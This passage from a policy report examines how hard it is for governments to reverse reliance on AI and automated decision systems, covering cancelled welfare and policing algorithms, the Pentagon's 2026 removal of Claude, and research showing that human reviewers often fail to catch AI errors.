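Replacing staff with AI may be hard to undo because institutions change course when someone inside them objects. For example, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged that a warning of American nuclear missiles was false and did not pass it on. An AI system has no career to risk and no reason to challenge its superiors. An agency that replaces its staff with AI therefore loses the people most likely to tell it that it has made a mistake.

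Their government examples don't establish that the damage is permanent. One is Elsa, an AI assistant at the US Food and Drug Administration, which reportedly invents studies. But the agency's own employees reported this, so the agency still had the expertise to catch the errors. Another is the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, which they accuse of sidelining human experts in favour of AI. Political leaders decided to remove those people, and might have made similar cuts without AI.

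Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, responded to Hartzog and Silbey's claim that AI destroys institutions by asking what AI is being compared with. He argues that they describe institutions as they are meant to work, whereas many real ones work badly. For example, a person who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, thinks this partly misses the point because the original essay is more about an institution's norms and practices than its output. But he adds that those norms were weakening long before AI, which may only be speeding up their decline. If so, removing AI from a troubled agency would not by itself repair it.

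### Is there a point of no return?

Sahoo proposes a "reversibility threshold", a point past which an institution can no longer rebuild its human capacity by normal means. Past that point, rebuilding would take so much money for so long that a rational institution would choose more AI instead. Sahoo is describing a world with artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task), but the idea would matter for ordinary agencies too.

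The paper models the loss with a simple equation. Let H be an institution's capacity to question and change what AI recommends, and D the share of decisions it delegates. Then:

H next year = H this year × (1 − eD − a)

Here e is the yearly loss of capacity caused by delegation, and a is the additional loss in years when people don't exercise that capacity. Sahoo sets e at 8% and a at 9%, so an institution that delegates everything and never practises loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year. After ten years it has about 16% of its original capacity left.

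Sahoo finds that institutions cross the threshold in 15 to 20 years at these rates, 40 to 50 years at slower rates, and 8 to 12 years at faster ones. Common safeguards, such as formal ways to contest decisions, delay the crossing but don't prevent it. Sahoo concludes that the threshold exists whatever the rates, and that only deeper changes, such as constitutionally protected budgets and decisions reserved for people, would preserve human capacity.

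The equation can't support that conclusion. The number in brackets is never greater than one, so capacity can fall but never rise. The equation has no term for hiring or training. As long as delegation continues, capacity will eventually drop below any threshold, but the model doesn't address whether people could rebuild it. One of the paper's charts describes capacity recovering under the strongest protections, which the published equation cannot produce.

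Sahoo also gives no value for the threshold. If delegation is total and nobody practises, the different dates given for crossing it imply thresholds from about 1% to 13% of the original capacity. The evidence for the yearly rates is also weak. For the first, Sahoo cites a 1989 book as evidence of what happened when Britain privatised prisons, but the country's first modern private prison opened in 1992. For the second, Sahoo cites a paper as showing that complex skills fade by 10–20% a month, but the paper is titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*.

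The proposed warning signs are more useful than the model. They include how long experts stay in their jobs, how much slower people are than the AI system, and how often officials challenge its recommendations. An agency could track all three, which would suggest which way it is heading but not how close it is to a threshold. Some of the signs are also ambiguous. Officials may challenge a system less because they have stopped thinking, or because it now makes fewer mistakes. Sahoo treats the location of the threshold as an open research question, and Kulveit and colleagues treat tipping points in general the same way.

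The appeals office now has ten referees and would need 40 to work without the tool. If each experienced referee can train one newcomer a year while still deciding appeals, the office could grow to 20 referees in the first year and 40 in the second. Starting with five, it would need three years, and starting with one, six years. With none, it would have to find trainers elsewhere. In this example, returning to human judgement becomes gradually harder as experienced referees leave, and abruptly harder only when the last one goes.

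The answer also depends on how quickly the office has to stop using the tool. If it switches the tool off at once, its ten referees can decide only 750 of the 3,000 appeals that arrive each month. If the tool is safe enough to keep running while the newcomers train, the office can avoid a backlog. A planned reversal may remain possible long after an emergency one has become unworkable, but an agency that discovers its system is unlawful or dangerous may have to stop using it at once.

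### Could AI make it easier to leave?

So far, better AI has only made reversal harder, but it could also make parts of it easier. An agency could use AI to convert case records from a supplier's format into an open one and to rewrite the software that depends on them. Staff can check much of this work automatically, and METR's results suggest that such tasks suit AI well. Kinniment and colleagues find that, on coding tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested.

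AI could also help preserve expertise. A model could interview referees before they leave, compare thousands of old rulings and draft a manual explaining how the office handled difficult cases. It could write practice appeals for newcomers and comment on their answers. If this let each experienced referee train three people a year instead of one, the office could grow from 10 referees to 40 in one year instead of two.

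An experienced referee would still have to check the manual and mark the hardest practice cases, which depend on the kind of judgement AI is weaker at, so the agency would need to start before its experts left. AI training tools also would not restore the lost salaries to the budget or reduce the number of appeals.

The same tools would also make it cheaper to switch to another AI supplier. A new supplier would need the converted data and perhaps the manual, but the office wouldn't have to hire 30 referees. So better AI may free a government from a particular company but leave it just as dependent on AI.

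## What happened when governments cancelled automated decision systems?

Governments have already given up dozens of automated systems, and those cases are the best evidence so far of how hard it is to stop using one. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), the most detailed study, from the Data Justice Lab research group, identified 61 systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had planned or used and then paused, cancelled or banned. The list includes any technical system that helps or replaces a human decision-maker, so it covers simple formulas as well as AI.

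### Sixty-one pauses and cancellations

No government kept a list of cancelled systems. Between February and September 2020, the researchers asked academics and campaigners for examples from their own countries, and searched news reports, government documents and websites. They then investigated 12 cases more closely, four each in fraud detection, child welfare and policing, and interviewed 23 people.

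Of the 61 cases, 33 were in North America, ten in the United Kingdom, 11 in the rest of Europe, and seven in Australia and New Zealand. Policing and justice accounted for 32 cases, welfare and benefit fraud for 12, child protection for five, education for four and immigration for three. The remaining five involved finance, border control, health and a smart-city project. About half of the policing and justice cases concerned facial recognition. Sixteen public bodies gave it up or banned it, and one company, Clearview AI, stopped selling it in Canada.

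Public bodies stopped 31 of the systems after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. In 18 cases they imposed a ban or moratorium in advance. So in about half of the cases there was little or nothing to dismantle, although some police forces may have tried facial recognition before their city banned it.

Most decisions had more than one cause, so the counts below overlap.

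| Factor in the decision | Cases |
|---|---|
| Officials doubted that the system was effective | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Officials' concerns about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Supplier withdrew the system | 3 |
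| Other | 5 |

Officials' own doubts were the most common reason for cancelling systems, but officials often faced outside pressure too. Of the 31 systems already in use, 17 had attracted critical media coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or a legal challenge. Of the 19 cases of legal action, nine were bans passed by city councils and ten were legal challenges. Eight of the challenges succeeded, one was still undecided, and in one the government gave up its system before the court could review it. Redden and colleagues took most of these factors from published documents and warn that it was often hard to tell how much media coverage had influenced a decision.

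The German state of Baden-Württemberg tested a predictive policing system called PRECOBS for four years, commissioned an independent review and decided, under little pressure, not to continue. Police in Los Angeles had used a similar system, PredPol, since 2009. They dropped it in 2020, after a local coalition campaigned against its effect on Black and Latino residents and an inspector general reported several problems.

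### How England dropped its grading algorithm in four days

A-levels are the exams that decide most university places in England. When the government cancelled them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, schools estimated a grade for each student. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then used an algorithm to make standards consistent between schools. According to Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades*, this process lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades.

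The results came out on 13 August. On 17 August, after protests by students, the government and Ofqual replaced them with the teachers' original grades. The announcement, *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*, admitted that the system had led to "too many inconsistent and unfair outcomes". Students could keep their calculated grade if it was higher than the one their teachers had given.

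The government could act this quickly because teachers had already made a decision about every student before the algorithm ran, so nobody had to hire staff or reopen hundreds of thousands of cases. The algorithm was also new, and schools had not reorganised any of their work around it.

Even so, universities had begun to fill their places using the original results. Ministers lifted the cap on student numbers, but Times Higher Education's *U-turn on A-level grades leaves university admissions in disarray* (2020) reported that universities still might not have room for everyone who now qualified. The original problem also remained, because nothing now corrected for schools that had graded generously.

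### Why Arkansas did not simply return to nurses

In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person received through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In January 2016 the state gave this decision to a formula, which sorted people into groups by their diagnosis and their answers to questions about their needs. Legal Aid of Arkansas reported in *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016) that 47% of the people in the programme lost hours. One of them was Ethel Jacobs, a bedridden 90-year-old with advanced dementia and a feeding tube, whose care fell from 46 hours a week to 35.

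Seven people sued in January 2017, and within two weeks a judge protected them from further cuts. The formula stayed in force for everyone else until May 2018, according to the timeline in the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. The judge then barred it statewide because officials had not properly told the public what they were changing. The ruling did not decide whether the formula assessed people accurately.

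The claimants' lawyers argued that nurses could now decide again. But the federal government had approved the programme on the understanding that Arkansas would use an objective tool, and it paid about 70% of the cost. A federal official told the state that the government would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in *DHS told to apply disabled-care tool*. The lawyers replied that federal rules did not require an algorithm, and that nurses had used their discretion alongside an electronic assessment until 2016.

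While this argument went on, the state built up a backlog. By June 2018 it had 870 unprocessed applications and another 1,360 people due for their annual assessment, in a programme that served 8,800. The state had also tried to bring the formula back through an emergency rule, and the judge held it in contempt of court.

Arkansas eventually adopted a new type of assessment, and claimants sued again. One of them, a 71-year-old with leukaemia, had lost nine of her 33 weekly hours of care, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *2nd suit filed over in-home care cuts*. In 2023 the state agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a case that three disabled people had brought over cuts to their care. Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Fall of an Algorithm* that hundreds of others with similar cuts received no compensation.

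Arkansas may well have had enough nurses, but the dispute was more about whether they were allowed to use their judgement. The state's funding depended on a method that federal officials interpreted as leaving no room for it.

### Idaho's missing replacement

No court ordered Idaho to stop using its home-care algorithm entirely, and the state was still using it in 2025. Johnson and colleagues nevertheless discuss it among the systems that courts ended.

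Adults with developmental disabilities sued in January 2012, after Idaho reduced their Medicaid budgets. In March 2016 a federal judge ruled that the tool used to set the budgets was so unreliable and arbitrary that it violated their constitutional right to due process. The two sides then agreed in a settlement that Idaho would develop a better tool, ideally by 2019, and keep using the old one until the new one was ready. To protect people in the meantime, the state keeps each person's budget at the highest level they have received since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*.

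The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) describes what went wrong next. Idaho chose an assessment from an outside publisher and had it nearly ready by the court's deadline of June 2022. Federal officials wanted the state to run the old and new assessments side by side for a time, but Idaho decided on its own to wait instead. Meanwhile, claimants asked to see the new assessment's user manual, and the publisher refused. When the court ruled that claimants must be able to see it in some circumstances, the publisher stopped working with Idaho. The judge held the state in contempt for the delay but accepted that it had made serious efforts.

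The claimants had proposed relying more on human judgement. Officials would set each person's budget by adding up the cost of the services they approved in that person's annual plan, and would use the old tool only for people who asked for a budget calculated with it. Idaho objected that this would need federal and legislative approval, might raise costs and create waiting lists, and would take as much work as introducing a new tool. The judge agreed that the proposal would delay the old tool's replacement and rejected it.

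A reform that is delayed for years can lose its funding before it starts. In January 2026, 14 years after the lawsuit began, Idaho was "back to square one", according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026). News From The States reported that lawmakers then moved to cut $21.8 million from payments to care providers, partly because some of that money was meant for services linked to the tool that never arrived.

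### What made leaving easier

Oregon's system was much simpler to cancel. The state's human services department had spent four years piloting a model that predicted the risk of child maltreatment, to help staff screen calls about children. The department decided to stop using the model two weeks after an Associated Press investigation, and after a US senator had asked about racial bias. Staff could still screen calls without it. As far as Johnson and colleagues could establish, however, the department did not reopen the investigations it had closed while using the model.

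| System | Time to withdrawal | Trigger | What followed | Human decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-level grades, England | 4 days after results | Public protest | Teachers' grades | Teachers had already graded every student |
| Child-welfare screening, Oregon | 4 years into a pilot, 2 weeks after a press report | Press report and a senator's questions | Screening without the tool | Staff still screened calls |
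| Home-care hours, Arkansas | 28 months after introduction | Court ruling | A backlog, then a new assessment | Nurses had lost the authority to set hours |
| Home-care budgets, Idaho | Incomplete 14 years after the lawsuit | Court ruling | The old tool, with protected budgets | The settlement planned a new tool instead |

England and Oregon could stop using their systems quickly because people were still doing the work and had the authority to decide. In Arkansas and Idaho, officials treated a standardised tool as a requirement, so when they dropped one tool they had to find another. Four cases can't prove a general rule, but they suggest that an agency should ask both who would be able to decide without the system and who would be allowed to.

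Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms used by governments and companies, and found that most of the systems that ended did so because their owners chose to stop using them. Withdrawal took far longer, often several years, when courts or regulators had to force it. The Idaho claimants' legal team spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to reach their settlement.

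Critics also have to know that a system exists before they can challenge it. Pittsburgh tried out predictive policing for more than a year before the public found out. In Missouri, legal aid groups gathered evidence before the state's proposed home-care formula took effect. They worked with nurses to fill in assessments for 1,200 patients and estimate how the formula would affect them.

Contracts can also slow a government's exit from an automated system. Indiana hired a company to automate its welfare system, and thousands of people lost food stamps or health cover. Redden and colleagues report that the company still expected the state to honour the contract, and that the two fought a long and expensive court battle.

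### Are newer systems harder to remove?

Most known cancellations from 2025 and 2026 involved projects that no agency relied on yet. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had shelved at least six AI prototypes by January 2025, according to Toth (2025), in *AI use for welfare system in doubt as scale of DWP setbacks revealed*. One, Aigent, summarised evidence for decision letters about disability benefits, and another, A-cubed, gave jobcentre staff quick access to advice. Two months earlier, the department had presented both as examples of what AI could do for its staff. A government spokesperson said such trials are deliberately short and not all should become permanent.

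IBTimes UK reports that the same department is testing a model to select Universal Credit claims for review and has said it will consider alternatives if the model performs badly, which should be easy during a trial.

New Zealand paused Project Whetū, a planned computer system for handling family violence cases, in December 2025. Officials had spent $2 million and found no sustainable way to fund and run it. The project was a shared case file with alerts rather than an AI decision-maker, but it shows what can happen when a government stops a system before it replaces the old process. Agencies kept their mostly manual processes, and officials considered using an Excel form because it was free, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Government shelves proposed system to 'transform' responses to family violence*. Officials also warned that agencies would lack a shared view of the information they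 needed to assess risk. An agency that hasn't replaced its old process can keep using it, but that process may be poor.

These examples are not a full count, and few of them involve systems in regular use, though the Pentagon's removal of Claude does. Nobody appears to have compared how hard older and newer systems are to remove, so any answer about the difference has to rest on argument.

A language model could be harder to give up because staff may use the same product for dozens of tasks, and switching it off would disrupt all of them. Secrecy about how a product works, which ruined Idaho's plan, could also be a bigger problem with models that even their makers can't fully explain. But many newer tools only summarise files or draft text, and an official still makes the decision, as in Oregon.

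Older cases suggest that what an agency stops doing for itself when it adopts a system may matter more to reversal than how advanced the system is. Idaho's budget tool is far simpler than a language model, and the state has failed to replace it. Los Angeles police gave up PredPol after 11 years, presumably because officers could still plan patrols without its forecasts.

### Why the record may make leaving look easier than it is

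Redden and colleagues could not say how often governments cancel automated decision systems, because they collected 61 cases of cancelled systems and most of the governments they studied published no register of all their systems. The cancellation rate would be 61% if those governments had run 100 systems, but about 0.6% if they had run 10,000.

Johnson and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they included campaigns that had not succeeded. Of their 40 systems, 24 (60%) had ended and 16 were still in use. That share is not a success rate, because the researchers picked cases with enough public documentation to study, from a range of fields, and counted a product as abandoned if even one customer had given it up. PredPol, for example, counts as abandoned although only some of the police departments using it had stopped.

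Publicity also affects which cancellations researchers find. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 systems that companies or public bodies had abandoned between 2016 and 2025. Organisations had already deployed 85% of them, compared with about half of the Data Justice Lab's cases. The gap is probably because the database relies on public reports, which seldom cover projects that officials quietly drop before launch, whereas the Data Justice Lab counted bans on facial recognition.

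Chappidi and Singh also surveyed people who build and manage AI systems, to find cases that never became public. They conclude that organisations often stop for reasons that have little to do with ethics. The possible reasons they list include cost, unsuitable data, a shortage of expertise and a change in management's priorities.

Many cancelled systems were also failing, or at least officials thought they were. An agency loses little when it gives up a tool that doesn't work. The studies cover few cases where an agency had come to depend on a system before the system proved unlawful or unsafe. Some systems also had little time to change the agencies that used them. Illinois used its child-welfare model for about two years, and police in Durham, England, used a tool for assessing suspects for about four.

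Finally, these studies recorded whether governments stopped using a system, but not how well people made the decisions afterwards. Michigan is the clearest example. From 2013 to 2015, its unemployment agency used a program to automatically accuse claimants of fraud, and some of those wrongly accused went bankrupt or lost their homes. The agency stopped using the program for this purpose under pressure from the federal government and a lawsuit, and in 2017 the state passed a law requiring people to make these decisions. This was a full reversal, but Redden and colleagues give no figures on how accurate, fast or consistent the human investigators were afterwards.

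The Arkansas judge ordered the state to publish how many people its nurses had assessed each month before it started using the formula. Such figures would help an agency work out how many nurses it needs to replace a formula with human judgement, but they don't show how well the nurses assessed people.

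## What did the Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026 show?

Unlike the prototypes that Britain shelved, Claude was in regular use when the US government ordered its removal. The Pentagon had used the model since 2024 and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with its maker, Anthropic, in July 2025. Removing Claude took about seven months, while American forces were fighting Iran.

### The dispute with Anthropic

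Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for any lawful purpose. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that no supplier would hold a veto over the department.

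The Pentagon also argued that a model with built-in restrictions might fail during an operation. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two judges on a three-judge panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit accepted this as a reason to exclude Claude. A month earlier, the California court had ruled under a different law that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. The court also found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a copy of Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case in October, and *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the court will probably agree.

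Even the California judge accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier. For this report, whether the Pentagon could manage without Claude therefore matters more than whether it had the right to punish Anthropic.

### From the order to the last use

- **27 February:** Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase them out. The war with Iran began the next day.
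- **3 March:** Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.
- **6 March:** The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave units 180 days to remove Claude and set out when they could ask for an exemption.
- **2 April:** Davies restarted the 180 days.
- **10 September:** Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said that about 90% of the work had moved to other models.
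- **25 September:** The appeals court upheld the exclusion.
- **5 October:** The Pentagon said that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

News reports date the designation anywhere from 27 February to 5 March, and the California court's record explains most of the discrepancy. Hegseth announced the designation on social media on 27 February and made the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. The Pentagon issued a public statement on 5 March, according to *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026). The court dates Davies's first memo to 5 March, but CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, based on a copy of the memo, dates it to 6 March.

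The deadline also moved. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August and Davies's first 180 days on 2 September. The April memo, which Breaking Defense (2026) obtained, moved the date to 29 September. The Pentagon missed the original deadline by at least a month, but it may have met the last one, since its October statement did not say which day use ended.

Davies allowed exemptions only for critical missions "where no viable alternative exists", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). A unit requesting one had to submit a plan for managing the risk. Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon* (2026) reported that a government contracts lawyer expected "a flurry of waiver requests". Officials have not disclosed the number of exemptions granted, which would be a useful measure of dependency.

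Civilian agencies stopped using Claude much faster than the Pentagon did. The California court's record shows that the General Services Administration, which buys technology for the government, and the federal personnel office suspended Claude on the day of Trump's order. The Treasury removed it within a week. On 2 March, three days after the order, employees at the Department of Health and Human Services were told to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". These agencies had probably built less of their work around Claude, although the record doesn't show what their staff lost.

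### Why removal took months

The removal showed that the Pentagon had become locked in to a single supplier. Putting a new model on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but rebuilding the work around it takes much longer. The main example is the Maven Smart System, a platform run by the software company Palantir that analyses intelligence and helps the military choose targets. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* reported that Maven used prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software as well as change the model. Military developers had also made their own agents for searching large amounts of data, and expected to lose them.

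Replacement systems also needed security approval. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters in a report carried by Military Times that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. The whole phase-out took about seven months. One reason may be that some rivals had a head start. Elon Musk's company xAI received approval for classified use in the week of Trump's order, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon may also have shortened its usual checks. If so, leaving quickly increased the risk of undiscovered faults.

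Ongoing operations made Claude harder to replace. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to begin replacing the Anthropic tools in use against Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The Marine Corps moved faster. Three days later, one of its colonels said it would not use Claude in Maven, as Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (2026). In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

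Many users did not want to switch. Staff and contractors told Reuters that Claude was better than the alternatives and that some people were deliberately slow to replace it. A chief information officer at one federal agency planned to delay the switch because a settlement seemed likely. Contractors wondered whether to commit to another supplier or to leave in a way that let them return quickly. People who expected the ban to end had a reason not to rebuild their work fully around a replacement.

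Staff also had to learn how the new models fail. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the switch might slightly increase automation bias at first. People who had learned to spot Claude's typical mistakes could miss the different ones its successor made. Changing suppliers can therefore weaken human oversight for a while, even if the new model is just as accurate.

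### What made it possible

The Pentagon had other models to move to. OpenAI, Google and xAI already had defence contracts, and OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of Trump's order. In February, though, an official had admitted to Axios that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because rivals were "just behind" in specialised government uses (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). Michael later said that the Pentagon's mistake had been to rely on a single model. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin said it did not depend on any one supplier of language models and expected "minimal impacts" from dropping Claude.

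The Pentagon also had central authority. Hegseth could order every unit to comply, and the department set up a website for reporting progress. One official told Reuters that staff were obeying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Money also mattered, because the Pentagon could pay several AI companies at once, and Palantir, which had to do much of the rebuilding, held Maven-related contracts worth potentially more than $1 billion. Saunders called the cost of replacing the models "substantial" but gave no figure.

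The Pentagon could keep using Claude while preparing to replace it. Hegseth required Anthropic to continue its service for up to six months, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help with a transition. In court, Anthropic argued that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by calling Claude a security risk while demanding more of it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The removal therefore tested only a planned exit. If Claude had suddenly become unsafe to use, the Pentagon would have had to manage without it in the first weeks of a war, before the replacements were ready.

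A welfare agency trying to leave its supplier would have few of these advantages. It might have one specialised product, a small budget and a supplier with little reason to help, as Idaho found when the publisher of its new assessment withdrew.

### Did the switch disrupt the work?

Officials said the removal went well. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the replacement had no operational impact, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*.

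Users gave a less favourable account. Early in the phase-out, a contractor told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question, and Saunders described lost productivity. In September, an official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could achieve as much as four hours on government systems. But the official mainly blamed restrictions on those systems, such as being unable to build agents or connect AI to an inbox, so the comparison is weak evidence that the replacement models were worse.

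None of these accounts includes measurements of speed or accuracy before and after the change. Michael had led the failed negotiations, Palantir promotes the ability to switch between models, and users may prefer the tool they know. The newer models might also be better than Claude was in February but no better than the current Claude.

The accounts also conflict over when Claude left Maven. Michael said on 10 September that all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". On 5 October the BBC reported, citing several people familiar with the matter, that the Pentagon had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. They also said that Claude was part of Maven, but it is unclear from the report whether Maven was still running it that week. Both accounts could be true if the remaining use was outside the Maven and Palantir work. However, Kahn told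 the BBC that Claude's deep integration into Maven would have made it hard to remove quickly, and took the October date as a sign that such systems are "not just plug and play".

The government still wanted Anthropic's newest technology despite the ban. One of the BBC's sources said that Pentagon employees used the company's Mythos models throughout the dispute. The California court cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos. A government may find it hard to avoid a supplier whose next model is better than any other available.

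### Replacement by other AI

Hardly any of this involved people taking work back from AI. The exception came early in the phase-out, when an official told Reuters that staff were in some cases searching large datasets manually, with tools such as Microsoft Excel. Some staff could therefore still do this work, but the official's account doesn't show how many did, how well, or whether they continued once another model was available. Searching data is also only preparation for a decision.

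The Pentagon was expanding its use of AI elsewhere. In March, while Claude was still part of Maven, the department made Maven a "program of record", which makes it easier to adopt across the military, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026). By September, one official was refusing to meet staff about any product they had not run through AI at least once.

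According to the BBC's sources, officials used Claude to help identify potential targets and to write short briefs for their superiors, so it influenced what commanders considered. It did not make the final decisions, and Kahn described it as closer to a chatbot than an independent agent, with no connection to weapons. After the switch, a different model did the targeting and briefing work and influenced commanders in the same way.

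A return to human planning would have been a much larger task. On American television, Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. If so, planning 1,000 strikes every day without the software would take 14 overlapping teams of 50, or 700 planners. The Pentagon could need fewer planners if it chose to carry out fewer strikes. The figures come from a supplier with an interest in making the software look good, and they don't show whether the faster plans are as careful. Michael presented having several AI suppliers as the main lesson of the episode, but that would not provide the planners needed to work without AI.

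Clubic also reports how Palantir responded to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed at least 123 children. Bloomberg had reported that military staff relied too much on Maven's AI. Sankar disputed this and thought human error was likely, though the final official report had not been published. Palantir said it had since added AI agents to check one step of the targeting process.

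## Can officials recover judgement they have stopped exercising?

The Pentagon moved Claude's work to other AI models, so few of its staff had to find out whether they could still do that work themselves. They would have to if the work were returned to people. Reviewing a decision is different from making one, and people often review a machine's work badly. Yet many governments assume that officials stay capable of deciding as long as one of them reviews the AI system's output.

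### What reviewers miss

Automation bias can lead people to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when a disability examiner never opens a page that IMAGEN didn't highlight. It can also lead them to follow the system's advice when other evidence contradicts it, as when a referee signs a draft ruling that cites the wrong law.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's data protection law does. Fourteen emphasize officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm. The other seven require human input to be "meaningful".

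Green argues that none of these approaches protects people reliably. Restrictions on solely automated decisions don't cover most of the systems that have caused public anger, because an official already makes the final decision in those cases. An agency can also get round these restrictions by adding a person who approves everything.

Discretion helps only if officials can tell when the algorithm is wrong. Most of the research Green reviews suggests that people are bad at this, rejecting accurate advice and accepting inaccurate advice. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. When American judges depart from risk scores, they often do so to detain defendants whom the tool recommended releasing. They also tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

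Policies that require "meaningful" oversight generally expect reviewers to understand how the system works, to have the power to override it and to consider all the other evidence. But explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Green sees a deeper problem. An agency usually adopts a system because it outperforms the staff in some respect, then asks the same staff to check its work, which is harder than doing the original task.

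The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and that changing them raises the concerns that led the court to insist on discretion.

The evidence is less one-sided than Green's conclusion suggests. An evaluation that Green also cites found that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their risk model's errors. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found them no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. The experiment took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have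 made officials warier than usual.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, an analysis of 106 experiments, found that people and AI together usually did worse than whichever was better alone. They still did much better than people working alone, as Heydari (2026) notes in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*. AI advice therefore tends to improve an official's decisions, but governments can't rely on the official to correct the AI's mistakes.

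Most of this research is on people new to a system, but a referee might sign its drafts for years. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes experiments in which systems that gave direct answers were associated with more reliance over time than systems that supported people's own reasoning. When the system later gave incorrect guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at spotting even obvious errors. The article doesn't give the size of these effects, so it is hard to know how much they would matter in an office.

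Even experts can fail to notice that an AI system is getting worse. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports an experiment in which 48 physicians used an AI aid whose reliability fell over four blocks of cases. Only six reported noticing the decline, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes. Half of the physicians made their own assessment before they saw the AI's, and the quality of those assessments did not fall, so they could still do the task themselves.

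Better AI may make reviewers less careful. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that as a system's error rate falls, an organisation has to spend more to keep people vigilant. A referee who finds a mistake in every tenth draft has a good reason to read closely, but if only one draft in 500 contains a mistake, the referee may go months without finding any.

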